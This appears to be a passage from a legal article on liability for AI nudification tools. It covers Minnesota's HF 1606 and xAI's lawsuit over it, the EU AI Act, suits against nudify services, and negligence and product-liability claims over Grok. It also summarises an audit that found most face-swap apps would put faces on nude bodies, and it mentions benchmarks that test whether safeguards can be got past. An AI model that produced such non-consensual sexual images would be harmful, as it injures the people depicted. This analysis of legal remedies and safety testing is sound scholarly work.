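It also matters whether a court rules before or after plaintiffs can obtain the defendant's internal documents. The studios in *Grokster* had already seen such documents, while the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* lost before discovery. Victims of a secretive operator are likely to have to argue without them.

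None of these rulings binds a state court applying its own tort law to a nude image. *Grokster* and *Cox* concern copyright, and the other two concern federal statutes on terrorism and guns. But the Court drew on general principles about aiding a wrong, so state judges will probably find its reasoning persuasive. Legislatures can choose a different rule, as California did with its 30-day presumption and as Minnesota did with a law that goes much further.

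### Minnesota's ban on the function

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, usually called HF 1606, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bars anyone, not just the operator, from advertising or promoting such a service.

Nudifying an image means altering or generating it so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must look so real that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. The invented case fits this definition exactly. The definition fits less well when someone uses an adapter trained on a person's face to generate a picture from a text prompt, because there may be no single original to compare it with.

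The prohibition does not depend on intent or consent, so it applies even if the operator did not know about the picture, tried to prevent it or had a consent form from the person shown. Precautions help the operator only if they stop the picture from being made.

The Act exempts services that require the user's technical skill, defined as a substantial application of individual skill and judgement in shaping the result. The exemption is meant to spare traditional editing software such as Photoshop. The reasoning seems to be that easy tools do more harm because more people can use them. Molly Kelly, one of three women who testified about the same perpetrator, told legislators that a 12-year-old could make a nudified picture of a classmate while walking between lessons. But the Act doesn't say how much skill is substantial. Someone who installs an open-weight model, adds an adapter and marks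 the clothing by hand may well need substantial skill, while someone who runs the same files through a one-click program doesn't. Victims of skilled abusers suffer the same injury, and the exemption does nothing for them.

Under HF 1606, victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, including mental anguish, and for punitive damages and legal fees. Megan Hurley, another of the three women, testified that she missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt, so she could put a figure on part of her loss. A schoolgirl might be able to prove little beyond distress, and unlike the California law, HF 1606 guarantees no minimum sum.

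The state can also seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. One maximum penalty would equal the income from a million pictures sold at 50 cents each. That should deter any nudification service that expects to have to pay, but many don't expect to. A plaintiff who lives in Minnesota can sue there, but the Act can't make a foreign operator appear in court or pay.

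The effect on a general tool is different. Suppose a company handles ten million image edits a month for people in Minnesota and its filters fail once in a million. It would break the law ten times a month and risk $5 million in monthly penalties. Better filters would reduce the penalties, but no amount of care would eliminate them. In the earlier example, strict liability drove a useful general tool off the market for this reason. Here the company has the cheaper option of switching off one feature. Minnesota's lawyers point to a sworn statement in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted that it could selectively disable the editing feature in its image tool, Grok Imagine. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state by early September.

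### The First Amendment challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It did not defend nudification, which its own terms forbid. It argued that HF 1606 punishes lawful images along with abusive ones, and that the penalties are out of all proportion. TechSpot reports xAI's calculation that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, although that assumes the maximum for every one.

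Whether HF 1606 survives depends largely on how closely a court examines it. If the law restricts speech because of its content, as xAI argues, it must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what people say with it. On that view, a court would apply a looser test, under which a law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state compares nudification to other functions that courts have let legislatures ban, such as breaking the digital locks on films.

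The problem with Minnesota's definition is the range of pictures it covers. Its list of intimate parts comes from the state's law on sexual crimes and includes the buttocks, the breast and the inner thigh. In a September post collected in Masnick and Moody's *nudification*, a series on the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick gives the lawyer Kathryn Tewson's example of a woman who asks Grok to change the sundress in her own photograph to a bikini. As Tewson reads the law, Grok would violate it by making the change. Gizmodo describes another example, from xAI, of an image showing two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

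Minnesota's answers to these objections are uneven. It says that satire is safe because the law covers only realistic images, but a viewer who knows that a sumo match never took place may still believe that the bare chest looks like the governor's own. On consent, the state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is a fair point about nudity, but it doesn't help a customer who may want to see how a bikini would look on her before she buys it. xAI's own complaint mentions more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2026 alone, and the state's best argument is that xAI offered no comparable figure for the lawful images that the ban would stop.

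An earlier Minnesota law makes the comparison worse for the state. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a statute against sharing private sexual images without consent. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the passage in which the judges refused to recognise a new category of unprotected speech. The state's brief is therefore not quite right to cite the case as showing that such images have no constitutional protection. The statute survived strict scrutiny because it was narrow. It required intent and a lack of consent, and had exceptions for material such as journalism, all of which HF 1606 lacks.

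Liability without knowledge raises a further constitutional problem. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. It reasoned that a bookseller would then stock only what he had read, and the public would lose access to lawful books. HF 1606 imposes civil rather than criminal liability, and an image generator can inspect its output far faster than a bookseller can read. Even so, xAI can argue that it would have to block many lawful edits to be sure of stopping the unlawful ones. Minnesota replies that xAI plainly knows about the abuse, since it counts and reports it. That may be true of xAI, but the law also applies to companies that don't know their tools are being abused.

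The Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August that supported much of xAI's case. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026) notes that the department took no position on whether the court should block the law. The department argued that HF 1606 goes beyond federal law, which requires knowledge, applies to images of adults only if they did not consent, and exempts matters of public concern. It also warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Not every civil liberties group objected to the bill. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) records that the organisation supported it.

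At the hearing, xAI's lawyer said that Minnesota could repair the law by focusing on consent and distribution, and by adding a safe harbour for platforms that act in good faith. Requiring distribution would leave out victims whose abusers keep the pictures to themselves, and the state regards making the picture as an injury in itself. A safe harbour would turn the rule into something like negligence. A consent requirement would burden victims very little, because a woman who sues can testify that she never agreed. It would also resolve the bikini example. Minnesota could add this requirement without adding intent, and the operator would then bear the risk of being wrong about whether the person in the photograph had agreed.

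No court has ruled on these questions yet. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he left the First Amendment issue undecided and held that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law to sue, and Frank took the delay as a sign that it did not seriously fear harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". Masnick thought the reasoning about delay was wrong, because three months is an ordinary time to prepare a challenge to a new statute and xAI sued before the law took effect.

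xAI appealed the same day. Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, but on 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit did so, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought xAI likely to win, or may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay. For the time being, the strictest American law on nudification is not in effect.

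### The European rule

The European Union has settled on a rule between the two designs. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the EU's AI Act should prohibit putting a system on the market for the purpose of creating CSAM or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and it bars customers from using a system to create them. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

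The rule about reasonable measures applies to a nudification service disguised as a photo editor without requiring proof of its operator's intent, and it doesn't apply to a general tool whose operator takes such measures. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which measures are reasonable. Breaches of the Act's prohibitions carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fines don't go to victims.

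The table shows how these laws would probably apply to three kinds of service, assuming that Minnesota's survives.

| Law | App that advertises undressing | Photo editor that conceals it | General generator with good filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Liable, unless it can show another purpose | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| England, adult images | Guilty | Guilty if the circumstances reveal the purpose | Probably not guilty |
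| California | Liable | Liable if the victim can prove knowledge or recklessness | Probably not liable |
| Minnesota | Liable | Liable | Liable whenever a user gets past the filters |
| EU | In breach | In breach, for lack of safeguards if not for purpose | Probably not in breach |

### Finding the operators

The laws differ most in how they treat photo editors and general image generators. An app that advertises undressing is vulnerable under nearly all of them, but it is hard to find somebody to sue. San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, has had the most success. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites, which had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He used California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers act against businesses that break other statutes, including those on deepfake pornography and CSAM. No victim had to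 come forward or prove a loss.

By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One American operator, Briver LLC, settled, agreeing to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and accepting a permanent ban on running such sites. Several of the other defendants were in Estonia or the UK. Briver's payment was not compensation for the women in the pictures. The closures did not come close to ending the trade, since ISD counted 181 sites less than a year later.

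In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued ClothOff, one of the best-known services, in federal court. According to her complaint, she was 14 when a classmate used it on a photograph from her Instagram account. A clinic at Yale Law School is helping with the case, which seeks damages and an order that ClothOff delete the images and stop making others. Proving what ClothOff is for should be easy, but the defendant is a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe the people behind it live in Belarus. Three months after filing, they were still struggling to serve it with the court papers. Italy's data protection authority had named the same company in October 2025, when it ordered ClothOff to stop processing Italians' data, so the difficulty was evidently in reaching its owners. Even if the teenager wins by default, she may be unable to collect damages.

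In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong, alleging that it had repeatedly evaded Meta's checks to advertise the CrushAI apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta asked the court to stop the advertising and sought about $289,000 for the cost of dealing with it. This is a contract claim over Meta's advertising rules and doesn't rely on deepfake law, so Meta doesn't have to show that any particular picture was made without consent. No victims are involved in the suit, and any award would go to Meta. But Meta did have a named company to sue. Nudification services need customers, and buying advertisements on a large network leaves account and payment records that a website's anonymous owner would otherwise avoid.

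## Negligence when someone else makes the image

The company behind a general image generator is usually easier to sue than a nudification service, because it has a known address and enough money to pay. But it rarely wants anyone to make sexual pictures of real people, so a claim based on intent is likely to fail. Plaintiffs suing xAI over Grok have therefore added negligence to their other claims. A class action by women includes a negligence claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Three plaintiffs from Tennessee, who allege that Grok sexualised pictures of them as minors, base four of the thirteen counts in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on some form of negligence.

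Suppose the boy in the invented case had used the company's hosted generator instead of the undressing app, and its filters had let his classmate's picture through. To win a negligence claim against the company, the girl would have to prove duty, breach, causation and harm, all of which are open to dispute.

### Whether the company owes her anything

American courts don't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime. They make exceptions for some relationships, such as that between an employer and its employees, but rarely for a business and its ordinary customers. However, people who create a danger themselves owe reasonable care to those they put at risk, even if someone else's misconduct completes the harm.

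In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener who found its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to reach him and forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control the teenagers. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had created the danger and it could have foreseen that young listeners would drive recklessly to win.

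The girl would say that her case is stronger because the boy supplied only a photograph and a sentence, and the company's own servers made the picture. The Tennessee plaintiffs argue that the model refines random static into an image over many steps, none of which the user controls after typing the prompt. The company would reply that it supplied a tool, as a camera maker does, and at most failed to stop a customer from misusing it. If a court agreed that the picture was entirely the boy's content, Section 230 might also bar the claim. The comparison with a camera is weak for a hosted generator, because a camera maker never sees what its customers photograph and can't refuse to take the picture.

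The company could hardly deny that such pictures were foreseeable, but foreseeability alone doesn't always create a duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns argued that the makers should have distributed their guns more carefully. New York's highest court found no duty, because the guns had passed through several hands before they reached the killers and the court feared liability without a clear limit.

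Courts have disagreed about whether software designers owe a duty of care to people harmed by a user's misuse. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video-calling app hit a family's car and killed a child. A California appeals court held that Apple had no duty to the family to lock the app while people drove, although Apple had sought a patent on a way to do so. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), Georgia's Supreme Court revived a claim over a photo filter that displayed a driver's speed. It held that a designer's duty of care can extend to foreseeable misuse, even when deliberate.

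Neither of those drivers meant to hurt anyone, which makes the boy a harder case. But a hosted generator resembles Snapchat's filter more than a handgun, because the company serves the boy directly, without dealers in between, and can refuse him when he asks. California courts also weigh moral blame, the burden on the defendant and the prospect of preventing future harm. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that these factors can limit a duty but can't create one. A plaintiff there has to persuade the judge that the company created the risk and didn't merely fail to control it. That issue may come up soon, because a federal judge in California has refused to pause the women's suit against xAI or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

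The Tennessee plaintiffs also plead negligent undertaking. Under this rule, a company that undertakes to protect others and does so carelessly can owe them a duty it would not otherwise have had. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the careless work increased the danger or that someone relied on it, and a girl who has never heard of the company's filters hasn't relied on them. Awkwardly, a company that promises no protection avoids this kind of claim.

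### What reasonable care consists of

Courts rarely have figures for the cost of a precaution and the harm it prevents, so lawyers argue mostly about what similar companies do. One benchmark is Safety by Design, a set of principles for preventing child sexual abuse material that the charity Thorn published with All Tech Is Human in 2024. Signatories agree to keep such material out of training data, test models for misuse and keep looking for abuse after release. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) lists Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai among them. The principles concern children, which may be why Civitai could sign them while hosting tens of thousands of models that generate images of celebrities.

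The Tennessee plaintiffs draw on Thorn and other bodies for a longer list of precautions, which they call industry standard. Before release, a developer removes sexual images from the training data and hires outsiders to attack the safeguards. Once the model is in use, a filter checks each prompt, hidden instructions tell the model what to refuse, and a classifier (a program that sorts images by content) checks each picture before the user sees it. The company also compares files with a database of known CSAM, adds watermarks, reports abuse and removes images when victims ask.

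Only some of these precautions would have helped the girl. A database of known images can't catch a new one, and a watermark doesn't stop an image from being made. The plaintiffs also assert that nobody can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from making CSAM. If a court accepted that, reasonable care would require a company to give up adult content altogether. A narrower precaution would be for a hosted generator to refuse to sexualise any photograph that a user uploads. That would have stopped the boy, and the company would lose only the customers who want such pictures of themselves or of consenting partners.

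### What tests of hosted tools have found

The clearest measurements come from face-swap apps. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (2026) is the source of the 70% figure that Mai and colleagues cite. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng searched for "face swap" in Apple's and Google's app stores and found 420 apps. They excluded 265, mostly because the apps had disappeared, didn't work or couldn't combine two pictures of the user's choice. They then tried to use each of the other 155 to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. They tested each app with four pairs of images of AI-generated people, one pair each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. They used the apps' ordinary menus, paid where necessary and didn't try to trick the apps.

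| Result | Apple, 85 apps | Google, 70 apps | All 155 apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made all four images | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Made some of them | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

Only 19% of the apps had protection that worked every time. Half of the 16 apps with inconsistent protection failed only on people with dark skin. One of these was Reface, the most popular app in the sample, with more than 100 million installs on Android. The apps that made all four images had almost 60 million downloads from Google's store, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used*.

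These results would help a plaintiff prove breach. Thirty apps refused every attempt, so a nudity filter is feasible. The burden also looks modest, since 61 of the 109 unsafe apps charged for face swaps and could have spent some of that money on a filter. Eighty-one of the 155 developers disclosed in their privacy policies that they processed faces on remote servers, where they could check the images, while only 17 said they did so on the user's phone. Written rules made no measurable difference. Of the 38 apps whose terms required the consent of the person shown, 27 made all four images.

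The audit relied on a single search term, and some apps may treat generated test images differently from real photographs. It also tested only whether an app had a working filter, not whether a determined user could get around it. The second question matters more for the large commercial generators, which generally have filters.

Comparable tests of those generators are hard to run lawfully, because a tester who gets past the safeguards may have made an illegal image. Mai and colleagues note that US law has no exemption for such tests and that an English one, created in 2026, is not yet in operation. Researchers can use substitutes such as SafeGen-Bench, a benchmark that gives video generators text and pictures that are harmless separately but likely to produce something harmful together. A plaintiff who wants to compare one company's safeguards with its rivals' will probably need internal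 test results, which are difficult to get before discovery.

### Custom and ignorance

Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but following it isn't a complete defence to negligence. The developer of a face-swap app with no filter could therefore be negligent even if 70% of such apps have none. This rule answers the common objection that negligence lets an industry set its own standard. Learned Hand applied it in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand held the owner responsible and wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

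Plaintiffs can also use industry custom as evidence. In the Tennessee complaint, they argue mainly that xAI left out precautions its competitors had adopted. A company in that position can't easily claim the precautions were impractical. The remaining danger is that companies will keep their commitments vague, because a strict practice that becomes common is evidence against any company that falls behind.

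Another objection is that negligence can reward companies for not testing their tools. In principle ignorance shouldn't help, because the legal standard is what a reasonable company would have known, and by 2026 any reasonable provider of an image tool knew about nudification. But in practice, an internal report that predicted the abuse may be a plaintiff's best evidence, and a company that ran no tests has no such report. Federal rules of evidence stop plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, but they don't protect warnings that staff wrote before the injury.

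Courts can reduce this advantage by treating the failure to test as a breach in itself. The face-swap audit supports that approach, because if a small university team could test 155 apps by hand with generated images of adults, each developer could have tested its own app.

### When a statute sets the standard

A plaintiff can sometimes avoid the argument about reasonable care by showing that the defendant broke a statute that protects people like her from the kind of harm she suffered. Many states treat the breach itself as negligence, a rule called negligence per se. In California, the breach creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and harm.

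Negligence per se works best with statutes that require specific precautions, and few laws on sexual images do. The federal CSAM statutes that the Tennessee plaintiffs invoke forbid knowing production, distribution and possession. A victim who can prove knowledge can already claim $150,000 under Masha's Law, a federal provision, so she has little need for a negligence claim. The TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Daffalla and colleagues think it probably doesn't cover the apps they tested, which make pictures but don't host them for others to see.

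Minnesota's HF 1606 doesn't require intent, which makes it a better fit. But if a court used it as the standard of care, every nudified picture would count as a breach, and negligence would come close to strict liability. Courts can soften this by excusing a defendant that took reasonable care to comply. Victims would seldom need to rely on negligence per se, because HF 1606 gives them their own claim for damages.

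The EU's new requirement to take reasonable measures could matter more, at least in countries with a similar doctrine. German law, for instance, lets people claim damages from someone who broke a statute meant to protect them. German courts have yet to decide whether the new ban is such a statute.

### Whether a filter would have stopped him

The girl also has to show that reasonable safeguards would probably have prevented the picture. This is harder to show when users can try again. Suppose a reasonable filter blocks 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A boy who tries once will probably fail, but if he tries five times he has a 67% chance of getting at least one picture. The company could then argue that the lack of such a filter made no difference. She could answer that reasonable care includes suspending an account after two or three refusals. If a reasonable filter would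 block 95% of attempts, he would have only a 23% chance of success in five tries, so she could argue that the filter alone would probably have prevented the picture.

The company might also say that the boy would have used another tool. He would have had many to choose from. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found that searching for "nudify" and "undress" in both app stores brought up tools that could undress people in images among the top results. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), the 4chan study by Cui, Wu and Zhang, covers 24,105 items posted over 41 days and finds that open-source models with weak safeguards produced most of the images.

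This argument usually fails as a defence on causation. If it succeeded, each provider of an unsafe tool could point to the others, and the girl would recover nothing from any of them.

The argument can occasionally reduce damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed a live electric wire that killed him. The court said that if the fall would probably have killed him anyway, the power company would owe damages only for any suffering the shock caused. But the boy was already falling, and it is much less certain that a schoolboy refused by one image generator would look for another.

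There is some evidence that many would not. On 4chan, people typically asked somebody else to make the image, and only 22.6% of requests received a response. Some of the others may have been answered privately, but free models clearly don't enable everyone who wants a picture to make one. Daffalla and colleagues also cite an estimate that Grok users were making up to 6,700 such images an hour at the peak of the abuse on X, before the company put the feature behind a paywall. Nudification sites were already widely available, so the convenience of a mainstream tool seems to have increased the total number of images.

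Substitution is more relevant to how much care is reasonable. In the earlier example, moderate safeguards cost 2 and prevented 7 of harm. If a share *s* of that harm happens anyway through other tools, the safeguards prevent only 7(1 − *s*) and are worth their cost only if *s* is below 5/7, or about 71%. Mai and colleagues discuss a similar measure, uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what people could already do. They warn that it is hard to measure, partly because a controlled experiment could involve making illegal images.

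A court should be cautious about excusing a company because *s* is high. A high *s* depends on other tools remaining unsafe, and excusing each company for that reason would keep them unsafe. If courts required safeguards from every company, blocked users would have fewer places to go and each company's safeguards would prevent more harm.

### The boy's crime

Older courts often held that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed railway car and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway would not be liable if he had meant to start a fire. Most courts now ask whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. A company needs a nudity filter mainly because some users will try to undress people without their consent, so the boy did what the filter should have prevented.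 The company has a better argument against liability for unusual later events, such as a burglary by a stranger who recognised the girl from the picture.

Even if a court finds that the company's carelessness caused the harm, the company may not have to pay for the whole loss. Many states let juries divide responsibility between a careless defendant and a deliberate wrongdoer. In California, a careless defendant pays only its own share of damages for distress and other non-economic losses. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the blame for a shooting outside a bar to the attacker and 20% to the bar, and the bar paid only 20% of those losses. If a jury valued the girl's distress at $500,000 and assigned the company 20% of the blame, the company would owe her $100,000, and she would have to collect the rest from the teenager.

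This also weakens deterrence. The general tool in the earlier example caused harm of 10 without safeguards. If all of that harm were distress and the company paid for a fifth of it, it would owe 2. The moderate safeguards also cost 2, so the company would have no financial reason to install them.

### Distress without physical injury

Most of the girl's injury is emotional, and courts have long been wary of negligence claims for distress alone. They worry about invented claims and about liability to everyone a careless act upsets. Some states require that the carelessness put the plaintiff in physical danger, and others require that her distress cause physical symptoms. California requires neither, but under *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) people have no general duty to avoid carelessly causing distress, so a plaintiff must show that the defendant breached some other duty.

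Courts make exceptions for activities in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress. The traditional examples are telegraph companies that wrongly report a death and undertakers who mishandle a body. In *Molien v. Kaiser* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a man sue a hospital after it wrongly told his wife she had syphilis and their marriage broke up. The exception could plausibly extend to a service that edits photographs of strangers, because distress is the main harm a fake nude picture causes. Courts also have less reason to worry about invented claims when they can see the picture.

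Privacy torts avoid much of this difficulty because they treat the invasion of privacy as an injury in itself, so a plaintiff can recover for humiliation without physical harm. The women suing xAI allege intrusion into private affairs and appropriation of their likenesses, as well as defamation. But most of these torts require more than carelessness. Intrusion must be intentional, and California's statute on the use of a person's likeness, which the Tennessee plaintiffs invoke, applies only to knowing use. The statute also guarantees just $750 to a plaintiff who can't prove a larger loss. Privacy law therefore works well against the boy, but a careless company may escape it. In a negligence case, plaintiffs may find it most useful for persuading a judge that the law already protects the interest at stake.

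### Users who were only careless

Some users cause harm without meaning to. A parent might ask a generator to turn a photograph of a street party into a beach scene, and share the result without noticing that a neighbour now appears undressed. In the student article *Whodunit?*, Pearson argues that the law should protect such users from negligence claims. Users would be liable for what an AI system did only if they were at least reckless, meaning that they had thought of the danger and ignored it. The protection would not cover people with technical expertise in AI, people who had seen the same model cause similar harm before, or anyone who deliberately used a model obviously designed to be dangerous. Pearson's example of such a model is an AI pornography generator.

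The company that developed or marketed the model, rather than the user, would be responsible for careless misuse. Pearson reasons that ordinary users don't understand these systems and would avoid many harmless uses if they feared being sued. Developers know more about which requests cause trouble and can block them more precisely.

The shield would not leave the girl worse off, because the boy acted deliberately. But Pearson would also excuse developers when users act maliciously, comparing developers to gun makers. Most people who make non-consensual sexual images know what they are doing, so this would excuse the company in the cases that matter most. It also conflicts with his reason for making developers pay for careless misuse, because a company that can recognise and block a careless request can often block an openly malicious one too.

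Pearson also suggests that a company could remove its users' protection by requiring a tutorial at sign-up, since users would then know the dangers. A parent who clicked through it would again be liable for carelessness, and the company would have shifted the risk back to someone much less able to prevent the harm or pay for it.

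## Strict product liability and the Grok lawsuits

The girl in the invented case could also bring a strict product liability claim against the company. She would have to prove that it sold a product, that the product had a defect, and that the defect caused an injury for which the law allows compensation. Since January 2026, several people have made this claim against xAI over sexual images that Grok generated from their photographs.

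### Whether an image generator is a product

American courts developed strict product liability in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for physical goods. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar way. An image generator isn't tangible, and users of a hosted one never receive a copy of the model.

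Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopaedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for the book's contents. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and it suggested that software might also count as a product.

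Two California judges disagreed in 2023 about whether product liability applies to social networks, in lawsuits that accuse the networks of addicting children. Carolyn Kuhl, in state court, dismissed the product claims because a social network isn't a tangible product, though she let a negligence claim continue. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in federal court, considered whether each feature of the networks resembled part of a physical product or was closer to ideas and expression. She let the plaintiffs treat weak age checks and parental controls as possible defects.

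The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) made a similar distinction. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues quote the court's conclusion that the chatbot app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review that ruling. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have not yet adopted a general theory of defect for AI.

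The girl would have the best chance if a court looked at the tool's features individually. She could argue that a missing nudity filter is like a missing age check. The company would answer that she was hurt by a picture, which is expression. Her argument seems stronger because she objects to what the tool did to her photograph, not to any idea the result conveys.

### What counts as a defect

Courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is an error in making one unit, such as a hidden crack in a bottle. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it.

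A warning would not have helped the girl, because the boy wanted the result he got. Manufacturing defects fit software poorly because every user runs the same model. The *Class Action Complaint* in the first class action against xAI, filed in January 2026, nonetheless includes a manufacturing defect claim as a fallback. The plaintiffs could argue that a model that produces these images departs from its specification because xAI's own terms forbid them, although a departure that affects every user is a design defect.

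Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. This test works well for a car whose brakes fail, but it doesn't help the girl much if the "consumer" is the boy, because he got what he expected. The Tennessee plaintiffs face this problem in the March 2026 *Class Action Complaint*, where they allege that Grok is less safe than people expect but also note that xAI advertised it as a source of "spicy" content.

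The risk-utility test is more promising for her, because a court compares the design with a safer alternative. The burden of proof depends on the state. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In New York the plaintiff has to prove that the design was not reasonably safe, as Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design?* (2026).

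The result also depends on which benefits a court counts. The relevant benefits are those users would lose if the tool refused to sexualise photographs of real people, and they are small. A company like xAI will want to count everything its tool does for millions of people, but a safer design would keep nearly all of that.

The test may work less well against a nudification service. In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), victims of a gunman on a commuter train sued the maker of his bullets, which expanded inside the body. A federal appeals court held that the bullets weren't defective, because they did what the maker designed them to do. A nudification service could make the same argument, since a version that refused to undress people would be a different product. The *Restatement* has an exception for designs so dangerous and so useless that nobody should sell them, such as a toy gun that fires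 hard pellets at children. Courts have seldom applied this exception, but a tool for undressing strangers is a good candidate for it.

### Bystanders, misuse and emotional harm

The girl never bought or used the generator. Courts once limited product claims to buyers, but most now let foreseeable bystanders sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car crossed the road and hit another, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can inspect cars and choose a safer one.

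Few AI cases have tested this. Garcia's son was a user. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes seven California suits that accuse OpenAI of contributing to suicides, and the people in those suits were users too. The Grok cases are mainly about people whose pictures somebody else uploaded or altered.

A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that somebody misused the product in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. Misuse isn't automatically unforeseeable because it was deliberate. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), a casino entertainer was wearing an oversized mask of President George Bush when a customer pushed him over, and the weight of the mask injured his neck. The Nevada Supreme Court let him sue the mask's maker for leaving out a supporting harness, because a jury could find that the maker should have foreseen such an attack.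 By 2026 no maker of image tools could claim it was unforeseeable that users would undress people in images. The Tennessee plaintiffs also deny that there was any misuse, alleging that the people who made the pictures used Grok as xAI intended.

Her main difficulty may be the kind of injury she suffered. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues acknowledge that product liability usually covers emotional harm only when it results from a physical injury. They argue that courts adopted this limit to avoid an unlimited number of plaintiffs, and that this isn't a danger here because the only victims are the people pictured. That is a good reason to relax the rule, but judges would still have to agree to do so.

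### How strict the rule is in practice

The risk-utility test makes a "strict" claim about design much like a negligence claim. In the earlier example, a court would find the general tool defective without the moderate safeguards and acceptable with them, just as it would under the Hand formula. If the company added them, it would owe nothing for the remaining harm, so it would keep the tool on the market. It would withdraw the tool only if it had to pay for that harm.

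A strict liability claim still differs from a negligence claim. The girl would not need evidence of what the company's staff knew or how they made decisions. In California, gaps in the evidence about costs and benefits would count against the company, whereas in a negligence case they would count against her. Some courts also judge a design by what people know at the time of trial, even if the maker could not have known it when it sold the product, so in those courts a company gains nothing by not testing its tool.

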